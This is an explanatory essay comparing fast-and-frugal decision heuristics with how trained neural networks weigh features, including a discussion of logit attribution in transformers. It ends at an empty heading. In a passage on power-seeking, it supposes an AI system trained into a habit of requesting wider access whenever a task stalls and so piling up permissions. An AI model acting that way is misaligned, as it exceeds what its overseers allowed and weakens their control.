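# Are deep networks frugal? Learned policies compared with fast-and-frugal heuristics

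## Take-the-best, weighted sums and trained networks

In the psychology of decision making, a heuristic is a simple rule that lets people reach a judgment without considering all the information they could find, though psychologists define the word in several competing ways. Since the 1990s, the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have studied a family of such rules that they call "fast and frugal". Deep neural networks, the technology behind chatbots and game-playing programs, seem like the opposite, since they reach each answer by doing arithmetic on a very large number of quantities. Yet AI researchers often say that a network has learned heuristics. Whether the word fits depends on what the psychologists' rules require and what a network computes.

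Gigerenzer and Todd, in *Fast and Frugal Heuristics*, explain "fast" and "frugal" with a medical example. Staff at a San Diego hospital measure as many as 19 things about a newly admitted heart attack patient. The statistician Leo Breiman and his colleagues designed a decision tree that sorts these patients into high and low risk with at most three yes/no questions. If the systolic blood pressure is below 91, the patient is at high risk and the doctor asks nothing more. Otherwise, a patient under 62.5 is at low risk, and an older patient is at high risk only if their heartbeat is abnormally fast. The procedure is fast because it takes little computation, and frugal because the doctor looks for only some of the available information. It also doesn't add up the evidence, so a 30-year-old with a blood pressure of 90 is classed as high risk regardless of his age.

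### Cues and cue validity

A cue is a piece of information about an option that helps to predict the quantity someone wants to judge, like blood pressure and age in this example. Much of the research uses a simpler task than the hospital's. A person sees the names of two German cities and says which has more inhabitants. Useful cues include whether a city is a state capital and whether it has a team in the top football league.

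Some cues are better than others, and the usual measure of quality is cue validity. Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022), in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*, define it as

v = C / (C + W)

where C is the number of pairs in which the cue points to the right option and W the number in which it points to the wrong one. Only pairs on which the cue differs enter the count. If one city is a state capital and the other is not in 1,000 pairs, and the capital is the larger city in 800 of them, the validity of the cue is 0.8.

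A cue can have perfect validity and still be of little use. Berlin is both Germany's capital and its largest city, so the cue "is it the national capital?" correctly identifies the larger city in every pair that includes Berlin. But Berlin appears in only 82 of the 3,403 possible pairs in a set of 83 cities, so the cue can't distinguish between the cities in more than 97 per cent of pairs.

### Three rules for choosing between two options

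Take-the-best, the most studied of the fast-and-frugal heuristics, is a rule for pairs like these. It has three parts:

1. Search: look up the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stopping: stop at the first cue on which the two options differ.
3. Decision: choose the option that this cue favours. If no cue differs, guess.

Someone who follows take-the-best needs to know only the order of the cues and which way each one points. The order need not match the cues' true validities. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026), which uses the rule as one of its baseline theories of human choice, treats validities as subjective. People may learn them or infer them from instructions, or the task may fix them. Two people who both follow take-the-best can therefore choose differently.

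Wang and colleagues describe take-the-best as noncompensatory, because no combination of weaker cues can overturn a stronger one, and as lexicographic, because it works the way a dictionary orders words. "Azure" comes before "bad" because a comes before b, whatever letters follow.

Tallying instead ignores the order of the cues. The decision maker counts the cues in favour of each option, weighting them equally, and chooses the option with more. Allan Lichtman's "Keys to the White House" is a version for yes/no predictions. It consists of 13 true/false questions about the party in power, such as whether the economy has grown and whether the administration has avoided scandal. If eight or more answers favour the party, the model predicts that the party will win the next presidential election.

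The weighted-additive rule uses the most information. Each cue has a weight, and the decision maker multiplies each cue value by its weight, adds the products and chooses the option with the larger sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the option's value on the first cue and w₁ is that cue's weight. The rule is compensatory, meaning that weaker cues together can outweigh a stronger one.

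Suppose that options A and B differ on four yes/no cues, listed by validity, and that a "yes" speaks for an option.

| Cue | A | B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | 4 |
| 2 | no | yes | 3 |
| 3 | no | yes | 2 |
| 4 | no | yes | 1 |

A person who follows take-the-best sees that cue 1 favours A and chooses A without looking at the other three cues, which favour B. A person who uses tallying counts one cue for A and three for B, so she chooses B. A person who uses the weighted-additive rule also chooses B, because A scores 4 and B scores 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

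If both options instead have a "no" on cues 3 and 4, take-the-best still chooses A after checking one cue. Tallying gives a tie, one against one. The weighted sum is now 4 against 3, so its choice switches from B to A. The two weakest cues therefore decided the outcome under the weighted-additive rule, but could not have affected take-the-best. An observer who sees only the choices can tell these two rules apart by holding the strongest cue fixed, varying the others and checking whether the choice changes. A single choice of A is poor evidence for take-the-best, since a weighted sum also gives A in the altered version.

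Researchers often measure frugality, as Wang and colleagues do, by the number of cues a person looks up before deciding. In the table take-the-best needs one cue and the other two rules need all four. Its frugality depends on the pair, though. If the options had agreed on the first three cues, the search would have run to the end of the list. Tallying is simple in a different respect, since it asks for no weights but does ask for every cue. (Contests over which rule is more accurate, some of which take-the-best has won, are a separate matter from how the rules work.)

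Real people do not choose the same way every time, so psychologists who fit these rules to data usually add some randomness. *Closing the Loop* feeds the two tallies into a function called the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. If A has the score a and B the score b, the probability of choosing B is

e^(βb) / (e^(βa) + e^(βb))

β sets how strictly the choice follows the scores. At β = 0 the person guesses, and at large β she almost always takes the higher score. With tallies of 1 and 3 and β = 1, she chooses B about 88 per cent of the time. Language models apply the same function at their output.

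### How a trained network produces an answer

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes in numbers and outputs numbers. It consists of many units arranged in layers, and each layer works on the results of the one before. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A deep network has many layers.

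The first half of that operation is the weighted-additive rule. Suppose a unit has the weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, and receives +1 for each cue that favours A and −1 for each cue that favours B. For the table above it computes 4 − 3 − 2 − 1 = −2, and a negative sum stands for B. The second half allows a network to do more than compute one long sum. For example, a unit can add two yes/no inputs (1 for yes, 0 for no), subtract 1 and replace negative results with zero. Its output is then 1 if both inputs are "yes" and 0 otherwise. A later layer can give this combination its own weight, separate from the weights of the two inputs.

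Features are properties of the input that a network represents internally, such as this combination. In a network that classifies photographs, early layers typically respond to edges and later ones to things like eyes or wheels. In a language model, a feature might be that the text is in French or that a certain name has already appeared. Experimenters give participants a list of cues, but a network learns most of its features during training.

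A language model's software splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The network then uses an additional mechanism, attention, to move information between tokens. At each position it computes a score for every token up to that point, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their shares. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the next verb should agree with the plural "keys" rather than the singular "cabinet", and attention can carry the plural information from "keys" to the end of the phrase. The shares change from text to text, but the network computes them with the same weights.

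After the last layer, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with logits of 4 and 6, their probabilities would be about 12 and 88 per cent. A program around the network then picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass. To write a longer answer, the program usually adds the new token to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of 300 tokens takes about 300 forward passes. Even an older model such as GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 96 layers, represents each token with 12,288 numbers at every layer, and contains about 175 billion weights.

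Those weights come from training. A training program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output falls short of the training objective, finds the small change to each weight that would reduce the shortfall, and makes all those changes at once. It repeats this an enormous number of times. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes this kind of learning as a search for a function that performs well on a training objective. The two main objectives it lists for general-purpose AI are predicting how a truncated text continues and giving answers that human raters like. In reinforcement learning, the program scores the network's outputs with a reward and adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded outputs more likely.

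In ordinary use, a trained network computes its outputs with fixed weights. The amount of data and computation used in training is therefore a poor guide to whether the trained network is frugal. Similarly, a doctor may need years of records to find out which cue is the most valid, and then decide by that one cue in a second.

### Learned policies and the objection to calling them heuristics

A learned policy is the mapping from inputs to outputs or actions that a network learns in training. A chess network maps positions to moves, and a language model maps text to probabilities for the next token. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* distinguishes policies that rely on learned behaviour, such as a chess network that proposes a move instantly, from policies that plan explicitly by considering different paths before acting.

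The mapping alone does not show how the network gets from input to output. Two options with four yes/no cues each allow 256 different inputs. A table listing the take-the-best answer for all 256 would give the same choices as a person who follows the rule, but would involve no search or stopping. This difference matters to Wang and colleagues because they require a fast-and-frugal heuristic to specify the steps between information and decision as well as the decision itself.

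Some AI safety researchers describe learned policies as collections of heuristics, each formed during training and active in certain situations. On this view, a cleaning robot may have learned to reach for litter when it sees some, without having any general aim of a clean room. People use this description to argue that trained systems are not maximizers, meaning they do not pursue one final goal as far as they can. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) sets out this argument about future general AI and replies that a system guided by such heuristics could still seek power. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) argues separately, from the mathematics of dynamical systems, that we should not expect AIs to act as optimizers "without considerable effort".

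Against the label stands an objection in three steps:

1. A heuristic consults few cues and does not trade them off against each other.
2. A deep network computes weighted sums over thousands of features, in which weaker features can compensate for a stronger one.
3. So it is a mistake to call a learned policy a heuristic.

Take-the-best fits the claim about heuristics exactly, but tallying does not. Lichtman's model, a tallying model, uses all 13 of its questions, and eight minor advantages can outweigh five major failures. Gigerenzer's school also counts tallying as a heuristic, so either the claim holds only for some heuristics or it is a proposal to use the word "heuristic" more narrowly.

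The claim about networks combines a fact about how engineers build them with a guess about how they behave after training. A weighted sum permits compensation, meaning that weak features can together outweigh a strong one. Whether they do depends on the sizes of the weights and on which features occur together, both of which can be measured. The conclusion also depends on both parties meaning the same thing by "heuristic". A researcher who uses the word for any rough rule that works in familiar conditions could accept all of the objection's points about cues and sums and still call the robot's habit a heuristic.

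## What the word "heuristic" means

The objection to calling learned policies heuristics starts from the claim that a heuristic, by definition, consults few cues and does not trade them off. That claim is hard to check because researchers disagree about what the word means. The psychologists Shah and Oppenheimer (2008) complained in *Heuristics Made Easy* that it "has lost its meaning", since their colleagues had applied it to nearly every kind of decision process. Five senses cover most of the uses that matter for neural networks, and none of them requires a heuristic to use few cues.

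### Five senses of the word

Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier, in their 2011 review *Heuristic Decision Making*, define a heuristic as a strategy that ignores part of the information so that people can decide more quickly, more frugally or more accurately than with a more complex method. Tallying qualifies even though it uses every cue, because it ignores how valid each cue is. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier also deny that a strict line separates heuristic from nonheuristic strategies, since a strategy can ignore more information or less. On their account, a learned policy can be more or less heuristic, and finding out how much takes measurement.

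Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's experiments in the 1970s made heuristics famous as a source of mistakes, but the two worked for years without defining the term. In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) admits that their 1974 article gave no definition and presents one he later developed with Shane Frederick. On this definition, a person uses a heuristic when she judges one attribute of a thing by substituting a related attribute that comes to mind more readily. For example, someone estimating what proportion of long-distance relationships end within a year may go by how easily she can recall quick break-ups. This definition excludes anchoring, the pull of a recently seen number on an estimate, which was one of Kahneman and Tversky's original three heuristics.

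This definition doesn't depend on the number of cues. In one of their experiments, participants read a sketch of Tom W., a graduate student with a need for order, a dull writing style, a liking for corny puns and little sympathy for other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely he resembled a typical student in each, and another group ranked them by how likely he was to be studying them. The average rankings correlated at 0.97, even though the fields he resembled tended to have fewer students and the experimenters had given the second group reasons to distrust the sketch. Kahneman concludes that people judged resemblance when they were asked about probability. Judging resemblance means taking in the whole sketch, and a close fit on one trait can presumably make up for a poor fit on another. He describes impressions of this kind as fast, automatic and parallel, which sounds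 more like a forward pass than looking up cues one at a time.

Shah and Oppenheimer define heuristics by the effort they save. They measure the saving against the weighted-additive rule, which they treat as the optimal rule and also a very laborious one, and they find five ways to cut the work:

1. Look at fewer cues, as take-the-best does.
2. Make the cue values easier to find or remember. A car buyer notes that a Mini Cooper beats a Hummer on fuel economy and forgets by how much.
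3. Simplify the weights, as tallying does.
4. Combine less information. A person can set a minimum for each cue and take the first option that meets every minimum, without working out how good it is overall. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing.
5. Consider fewer options, for example only the first two phone companies that come to mind.

A rule needs to save effort in only one of the five ways to count as a heuristic. Tallying, in their catalogue, saves effort only through its weights. The catalogue also includes a weighted sum called "weighted pros", in which the car buyer gives each plus and minus a weight and chooses the car with the larger total. The network unit with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 does exactly this calculation.

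Computer scientists usually draw a different contrast, between heuristics and methods that guarantee a right answer. Simon and Allen Newell, who brought the word to wide attention in psychology in 1972, used it for simple processes that replace complex algorithms, as Shah and Oppenheimer report. In *Heuristics* (1984), the computer scientist Judea Pearl describes criteria for deciding which of several actions promises to work best, such as choosing a ripe cantaloupe by smelling the spot where it was attached to the plant. The smell can mislead, which is what people generally mean when they say that a heuristic comes without a guarantee. In noughts and crosses, "start in the centre" is a heuristic, but a complete table of the best replies is not.

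This contrast works well for games and puzzles. It is much less useful for a decision such as whether to accept a job, where nobody can specify the right answer in advance. No method for such a decision is guaranteed to find the right answer, so calling one of them a heuristic adds nothing. Even the opposition between heuristics and algorithms is unsettled. An anonymous reviewer of *Do Heuristics Exhaust the Methods of Discovery?*, a 2018 conference paper on making scientific discoveries by algorithm, remarked that the more common name for this was "heuristics". Both labels can fit a forward pass, which follows an exact list of steps and can still give a wrong answer.

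Writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, use the word differently, for a habit of response that training has strengthened, like the cleaning robot's. Research on marketing and persuasion had already used it in a similar way, for habits such as favouring products from a country one likes or agreeing with a speech because the audience claps. Shah and Oppenheimer object that such heuristics are little more than cues that people use when the cues are present, and that it is unclear whether using them saves any effort. The same objection applies to the robot's habit. The sight of litter triggers it, but calling it a heuristic doesn't show how much computation it takes.

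In *Heuristics* (2023), the philosopher Timothy Williamson declines to define the term precisely. He describes heuristics as rules of thumb that are fast, easy and reliable enough to be useful. He classifies new cases by their likeness to familiar ones, including take-the-best, sniffing food to see if it has gone off, the rules doctors develop for interpreting X-rays, and the shortcuts in the visual system that probably cause optical illusions. He also expects to find heuristics in artificial cognition. In *Heuristics in philosophy* (2024), he discusses a heuristic of adding up reasons, which lets many weak reasons outweigh a strong one. Of these examples, the doctor interpreting an X-ray is probably the closest to an image-classifying network, and take-the-best is the furthest away.

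### Four hard cases

Two of the cases in the table below need explanation. A statistician who predicts rents may have ten predictors, such as floor area and distance to the station, and drop six. The remaining four each keep their own weight. A chess program cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it stops somewhere and scores the position it has reached with an evaluation function. A traditional evaluation function gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, adds smaller terms for factors such as king safety, and subtracts the opponent's total.

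| Sense of "heuristic" | Tallying | Regression with predictors dropped | Chess evaluation function | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores information | Yes, the weights | Yes, the dropped predictors | Yes, all later moves | A matter of degree |
| Substitutes an easier attribute | No, people count on purpose | No | Nearly: material for winning chances | In some cases, perhaps |
| Saves effort compared with a weighted sum | Yes | Yes, fewer cues | No, it is a weighted sum | No |
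| Has no guarantee | Yes | Yes, any forecast can be wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Is a habit formed in training | Not necessarily | Loosely: past data set the weights | Only if engineers trained it | Yes, at least in part |

The regression shows that the 2011 definition doesn't always separate heuristics from weighted sums. The statistician ignores six predictors, often because a formula with fewer predictors forecasts new cases better, so her formula meets both halves of the definition. Yet few people would call it a heuristic, and it trades off its four predictors as freely as the full formula trades off ten. This is a problem for the objection, which treats weighing features and ignoring information as opposites, but not for Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, who draw no strict line. A network would be in the same position as the regression if training had left most features with a negligible influence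 on the answer.

The way she picks the predictors may itself be a heuristic. With ten predictors, a computer can try all 1,024 subsets, but with forty there are about 1.1 trillion. Statistical software often adds or removes predictors one at a time instead, which can miss the best subset. A computer scientist would be more likely to apply the word "heuristic" to this selection procedure than to the formula it produces. Similarly, training a network comes with no guarantee of reaching the best possible weights, so "heuristic" in the computer scientist's sense may describe the training better than the policy.

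The chess function is the clearest case of a heuristic that adds up values and trades them off against each other. Two rooks (10 points) outweigh a queen (9 points), and computer scientists have called such functions heuristics for decades. It also comes close to Kahneman's substitution, since it uses who has more material as a stand-in for who would win with best play. The programmer made this substitution deliberately, whereas the people in the Tom W. experiment apparently did not notice theirs.

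Whether the function saves effort depends on what it is compared with. It saves none compared with the weighted-additive rule, because it is itself a weighted-additive rule, but it takes vastly less work than playing out every possible continuation. Shah and Oppenheimer concede that some readers may find their choice of standard arbitrary. They defend the weighted-additive rule as the traditional standard and argue that other optimal rules make similar demands on people. That defence is good for human choices between a few options but weaker for machines. One forward pass through a large network takes far more arithmetic than take-the-best, but far less than a search that runs the same network on thousands of positions.

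A network could also substitute one attribute for another. Suppose engineers train a classifier on photographs in which the wolves mostly stand on snow, and the network then classifies animals by the background, labeling any large dog on snow as a wolf. For this to be a heuristic in Kahneman's sense, the background would also have to come to mind more readily than the animal. Psychologists can test for this in people, because judgments of less accessible attributes should take longer and suffer more when the person is also doing another task. The test has no obvious counterpart for the classifier, because a standard forward pass takes about the same time whichever feature decides the answer.

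### What counts as one cue

If frugality is a count of cues, it isn't obvious what counts as one cue. Shah and Oppenheimer point out that outrage at a crime can work as a single cue in deciding on a punishment, although the outrage depends on who was hurt and how badly. Sports commentators likewise speak of "athleticism", which one could break down into speed, strength and height. Shah and Oppenheimer treat something as one cue if people routinely register it in perceiving and thinking. This rule still leaves doubtful cases. People seem to judge a painful experience by the average of its worst and last moments, which researchers can describe as one cue or two.

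They do write that nobody should propose a "utility heuristic", in which a person considers a single cue, the total utility of an option, because she has to work out that total from several other cues. The same objection applies to networks. A language model's program may pick the token with the largest logit, but this does not show that the model decides by a single cue and is as frugal as take-the-best, because the logit is a total that the network needed a great many features to compute.

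The features in between are harder to classify. A network may routinely compute that a text is in French, which would make this feature a single cue by the psychologists' criterion. But the network also builds the feature out of many smaller ones. A researcher could therefore find a handful of cues behind an answer at a late layer and thousands at an early one. Any claim about whether a network is frugal has to specify the level at which cues are counted.

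### Does the objection equivocate?

An argument equivocates when it uses a word in one sense in a premise and in another in the conclusion. A quick test is to replace the word with its definitions. The objection then becomes that rules like take-the-best consult few cues and make no trade-offs, whereas deep networks weigh thousands of features, so learned policies are not habits of response that training has strengthened. This conclusion does not follow, because a policy that weighs thousands of features could still be such a habit.

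For example, the cleaning robot's network may have to combine thousands of features of the camera image to recognise a crumpled receipt as litter, with weak signs of litter making up for the absence of strong ones. Reaching for the receipt is still a heuristic in the alignment writers' sense, because it is a habit that training strengthened. Their sense never implied frugality, so the fact that networks compute weighted sums is not an objection to that usage.

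The objector could avoid equivocating by using "heuristic" in one sense throughout, but would then show only that learned policies are not rules like take-the-best.

Some people infer from the alignment writers' sense of "heuristic" that a trained system is not a maximizer. This involves two claims. One is that the system contains no explicit objective, meaning no represented goal that it uses to choose between actions. The other is that it does not behave like a maximizer. Frugality supports neither claim. A shopper who always buys the cheapest phone uses one cue, and she has an explicit objective that she maximizes. The computer scientists' sense doesn't support them either, because a chess program uses a heuristic to score positions and then maximizes that score when it picks a move.

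Satisficing comes closer, since a person who takes the first good-enough option is not maximizing. But she has set her minimum standards explicitly, so she still has something like an objective.

The trained-habit sense does support the claim that there is no explicit objective, though almost by definition, because a policy that consists only of responses to situations has no represented goal. But a network might contain hundreds of situational habits along with something that works as a goal. Researchers can find out whether a network does only by looking inside it or testing how it behaves in unfamiliar conditions.

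A policy that consists entirely of habits can behave like a maximizer. A table with the best reply to every position in noughts and crosses contains no goal, yet nobody can beat a player who follows it. An observer who watched only ordinary games could not distinguish this player from a program that works out its moves from the rules. If the rules changed so that three in a row lost the game, the program could use the new rule and play well, but the table would still list moves for the old game.

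A system made up of habits could also seek power, which is the risk that *Misalignment or misuse?* points to. Training might strengthen a habit of asking for wider access whenever a task stalls, because this helped to finish tasks. The system would then accumulate permissions that served no final goal. So if researchers could show that such a system had no single objective, that would remove one reason to worry about it but not others. The doubts about optimizers in *The Hot Mess of AI* do not depend on any definition of "heuristic".

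The charge of confusion is fair against people who take the word from one field and the properties from another. Shah and Oppenheimer thought psychologists had made a related mistake, because calling so many behaviours heuristic led them to overestimate how well they understood those behaviours. Researchers who report a "bag of heuristics" inside a network often mean that it contains many simple rules. They need evidence from inside the network to show this, since a heuristic in the trained-habit sense need not be simple. A bank manager who hears that a loan-approval network has "learned heuristics" may likewise expect a single reason for each refusal. Take-the-best would give her one, but a trained habit could base the refusal on several hundred features at once.

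## When one cue can outweigh all the others

For yes/no cues, a weighted sum agrees with take-the-best on every possible pair of options if the weights fall steeply enough from the strongest cue to the weakest. Weighing cues and deciding by one cue can therefore lead to the same choices, although the objection treats them as opposites.

### The condition on the weights

Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage, two of Gigerenzer's colleagues, worked out how steep the fall has to be. Hogarth and Karelaia (2003), in *"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies*, give their definition. List the weights from largest to smallest. They are noncompensatory if each weight is larger than the sum of all the weights after it:

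w₁ > w₂ + w₃ + … + wₙ
w₂ > w₃ + … + wₙ

and so on down the list. Martignon and Hoffrage call every other set of weights compensatory.

The weights in the first section's example, 4, 3, 2 and 1, are compensatory because 4 is less than 3 + 2 + 1. B therefore beat A by 6 to 4 even though the strongest cue favoured A. If the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, A scores 8 and B scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so the weighted sum and take-the-best both choose A.

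The weighted sum agrees with take-the-best on all other pairs too. Suppose two options have the same values on cues 1 and 2 and differ on cue 3. The first two cues add the same amount to both totals, so cue 3 gives one option a lead of w₃. The later cues can reduce that lead by at most the sum of their weights, which is too little to close it. The reverse also holds. If the first weight is no larger than the sum of the rest, take-the-best will choose an option with a "yes" only on cue 1 over an option with a "yes" on all the other cues, but the weighted sum will not.

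The numbers 8, 4, 2 and 1 are also the place values of a four-digit binary number. In binary, A is 1000 and B is 0111. People find the larger of two numbers of the same length by comparing digits from the left and stopping at the first difference. Take-the-best compares options the same way.

Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008) state the result as a theorem in *One-Reason Decision Making*, which also requires the weights to decrease in the order that take-the-best looks up the cues. So when the best linear model for a task has such weights, no linear model can predict more accurately than take-the-best.

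The condition gets harder to meet as the number of cues grows. The second-to-last weight must exceed the last, the one before it must exceed twice the last, and the minimum doubles at every further step. With ten cues, the top weight must be more than 256 times the bottom one. With a thousand, it must be more than 10³⁰⁰ times the bottom one. The 32-bit number format, often used for network weights, covers a ratio of only about 10⁸³, so a network with 32-bit weights can't hold a strict ranking of a thousand yes/no features in a single weighted sum. It could still have one feature that outweighs all the others together while the others trade off among themselves, as with the weights 10, 4, 3 and 2.

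### The same choices from different rules

A weighted sum can reproduce a rule's choices without following its steps, as can a table that lists every answer of take-the-best. Instead of using the San Diego hospital's tree, a doctor could give each patient 2 points for a systolic blood pressure below 91, 1 point for an age of 62.5 or over and 1 point for an abnormally fast heartbeat, and classify anyone with 2 or more points as high risk. She would classify every patient exactly as the tree does, but she would need all three pieces of information about every patient, while a doctor who follows the tree often needs only one.

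So a rule can be noncompensatory in its choices without being frugal. Gigerenzer and colleagues report a test of predicting which of two American cities had more homeless people per head. Take-the-best and a variant that looks up cues in random order used 2.1 to 2.4 cues on average. The two linear models used all six, and would have done so whatever their weights.

Psychologists also usually have to infer people's strategies from their choices. In an experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto, which Gigerenzer and colleagues describe, participants played bank consultants and judged which of two companies was more creditworthy. They had six cues about each company, such as its profitability and its employees' qualifications. After 24 pairs without feedback, the experimenters began telling them the right answer. Take-the-best determined the right answer in about 90 per cent of cases for one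 group, and a weighted-additive rule did so for another. Choices that fitted take-the-best became more frequent in the first group and less frequent in the second.

People evidently adapted to the feedback, but someone in the first group could have done so by giving the strongest cue a much larger weight and still adding up all the cues. Training a network resembles this kind of adaptation, because it changes the weights but not the adding. If the training data reward noncompensatory choices, the network can learn to make them without learning a procedure for stopping early.

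### How often real data fit

Weights that fail the condition often make little difference to the choices. Hogarth and Karelaia work through the case of three yes/no cues, which allow eight combinations of values and 28 pairs of different combinations. In 19 of these pairs, one option dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one, and any sensible rule chooses it. In the remaining nine pairs, the cues conflict. If the first weight is smaller than the other two together, take-the-best gets eight of the nine right. It fails only where one option has just the first cue and the other has just the second and third.

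The result is similar with four cues. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the weighted sum reverses the choice of take-the-best in only three of the 120 pairs of different combinations, and it ties in another five. The pair in the first section's table was one of the three reversals, so it made the two rules seem to disagree more often than they do.

These counts treat every combination of cue values as equally common, but in real data some combinations may be more common than others. In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Özgür Şimşek (2013) analysed 51 data sets from fields including medicine, sport, ecology and business, each with 12 to 601 objects and 3 to 21 attributes. For each data set, Şimşek fitted linear models to predict which of two objects has the higher value on some quantity, then tested them on objects not used in the fitting. Şimşek analysed both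 the original data and a version that split each numeric attribute at the median to make a yes/no cue.

Few of the linear models for the yes/no data had noncompensatory weights. The average share across data sets was 17 per cent, but the median was zero, and in 32 of the 51 data sets the share was below 1 per cent. Martignon and Hoffrage had earlier found such weights somewhat more often, in 4 of 20 data sets according to Gigerenzer and colleagues.

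Şimşek then found that the first cue, in order of weight, that differs between the objects nearly always favours the same object as the whole sum.

| Median across the 51 data sets | Original data | Yes/no version |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which one object dominates or the two are equivalent | 16% | 54% |
| Pairs in which one object cumulatively dominates or the two are equivalent | 62% | 89% |
| Pairs in which the first differing cue and the full sum agree | 85% | 96% |
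| Accuracy of deciding by the first differing cue, relative to the full sum | 96% | 99.6% |

Cumulative dominance explains much of the agreement. Şimşek illustrates it with two piles of American coins. One holds six dollar coins, four fifty-cent coins and two ten-cent coins, and the other holds three, five and one. The first pile lacks simple dominance because it has fewer fifty-cent coins, but it has cumulative dominance because it has more dollar coins (6 against 3), more coins worth at least fifty cents (10 against 8) and more coins overall (12 against 9). Knowing only the order of the coins' values is therefore enough to tell that the first pile is worth more. In such cases a weighted sum, a lexicographic rule and tallying all favour the same option, though tallying sometimes ties.

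The study has limits as evidence for take-the-best. Its lexicographic rule took the order and direction of the cues from the linear model, whereas a person would have to learn them some other way. The results also vary, and in one of the original data sets the first differing cue agreed with the sum in only 49 per cent of pairs. Still, in the yes/no data, weights that allowed compensation rarely produced it, and the same could be true of a network's weights.

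### What a language model adds up

A language model's last step is a weighted sum. GPT-3 ends with 12,288 numbers for the current position in the text, h₁ to h₁₂₂₈₈, and it has a separate list of 12,288 weights for every token in its vocabulary. The logit of a token is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by that token's weight. To find out whether "are" or "is" gets the larger logit after "The keys to the cabinet", one can subtract one sum from the other:

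logit("are") − logit("is") = (a₁ − b₁)h₁ + (a₂ − b₂)h₂ + …

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the weights for "are", and b₁, b₂ and so on are the weights for "is". If the result is positive, "are" is more likely.

A language model compares options much as a person compares two cities by the weighted-additive rule, except that it applies different weights to the same numbers, whereas the person applies the same weights to different cue values. The model's numbers are also graded rather than yes/no, and can be negative. Martignon and Hoffrage's condition on the weights doesn't apply directly, because a small weight can matter a great deal if it multiplies a large number. Whether one cue outweighs the rest depends on the size of each weight multiplied by its number.

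Researchers can also divide the logit according to which parts of the network produced it. Transformers such as GPT-3 alternate between attention layers and layers of ordinary units. Each attention layer contains several attention mechanisms, called heads, that run in parallel. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way of analysing how these parts work together. Every head and every layer of units adds its output to a running total, and the network computes the logits from the final total, as *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026) sets out in equations. The logit is therefore the sum of a contribution from each component and one from the token's initial representation.

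Suppose one head carries the plural from "keys" and adds 3.0 to the lead of "are" over "is". Another head picks up the singular "cabinet" and subtracts 1.2, and a layer of units subtracts 0.9 because "is" is the more common word. That leaves "are" ahead by 3.0 − 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.9, which would give it a probability of 71 per cent if these were the only two tokens. The first head outweighed the other two components combined, but the network still computed and added all three.

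Most transformers divide the final total by a measure of its overall size before the readout. The divisor depends on every component, so changing one contribution also changes the effect of all the others slightly. If the divisor were 2 in the example, the lead would shrink to 0.45 and the probability of "are" to 61 per cent. Dividing by a positive number can't by itself reverse a lead, though, and analysts often treat the divisor as fixed for a given text.

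Components also influence one another. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, separates a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logits, from its indirect effect through later layers that read that output. A head with a small direct effect may have a large indirect one. Some researchers have tried to go further and divide the output into one term for every path through the network. *The residual expansion*, a LessWrong post, takes this approach, but one commenter objected that non-linear components do not allow it. A non-linear layer's response to the sum of two inputs generally differs from the sum of its responses to each.

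### A network that adds up local evidence

Some image classifiers come much closer to plain addition. Brendel and Bethge (2019) built one, called BagNet, in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They altered a standard network so that each of its final features depended on only a small square of the image. The network computed 2,048 features for each square and used a weighted sum of them as the evidence for each label. A label's logit was the average of this evidence over all the squares.

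A BagNet takes an average, so it ignores where things are. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would be better evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle, since the model doesn't consider whether there is also a frame or a saddle. The model often recognised another label, the tench (a large fish), by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers like to hold up a tench for the camera.

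It nevertheless did well on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Using squares of 33 by 33 pixels from images of 224 by 224, it included the right label among its top five guesses 87.6 per cent of the time. With squares of 17 by 17 pixels it did so 80.5 per cent of the time, about as often as AlexNet, the network that started the boom in deep learning for images in 2012.

A BagNet's final step is fully compensatory. A square that looks exactly like a cat's ear makes the label "cat" more likely, but it can't rule out the other labels or decide the answer regardless of the other squares. If 500 squares each favoured "dog" by 0.1, the ear would need to favour "cat" by more than 50 to win. This fits the objection's description of deep networks well, except within each square, where the network combines pixels in more complicated ways.

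Brendel and Bethge suspected that ordinary image classifiers worked similarly, and tested this by blanking out parts of images. If a network only adds up local evidence, blanking out several distant patches at once should change the logit by the sum of the changes from blanking out each patch alone. This was roughly true of VGG-16, a popular network of the time, for patches more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts of the image. Their general conclusion, that current networks rely on many weak local regularities, therefore fitted VGG-16 best. It's also an old result about image classifiers, and is little evidence about transformers, in which attention can relate any part of the input to any other.

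### How a single input can still decide

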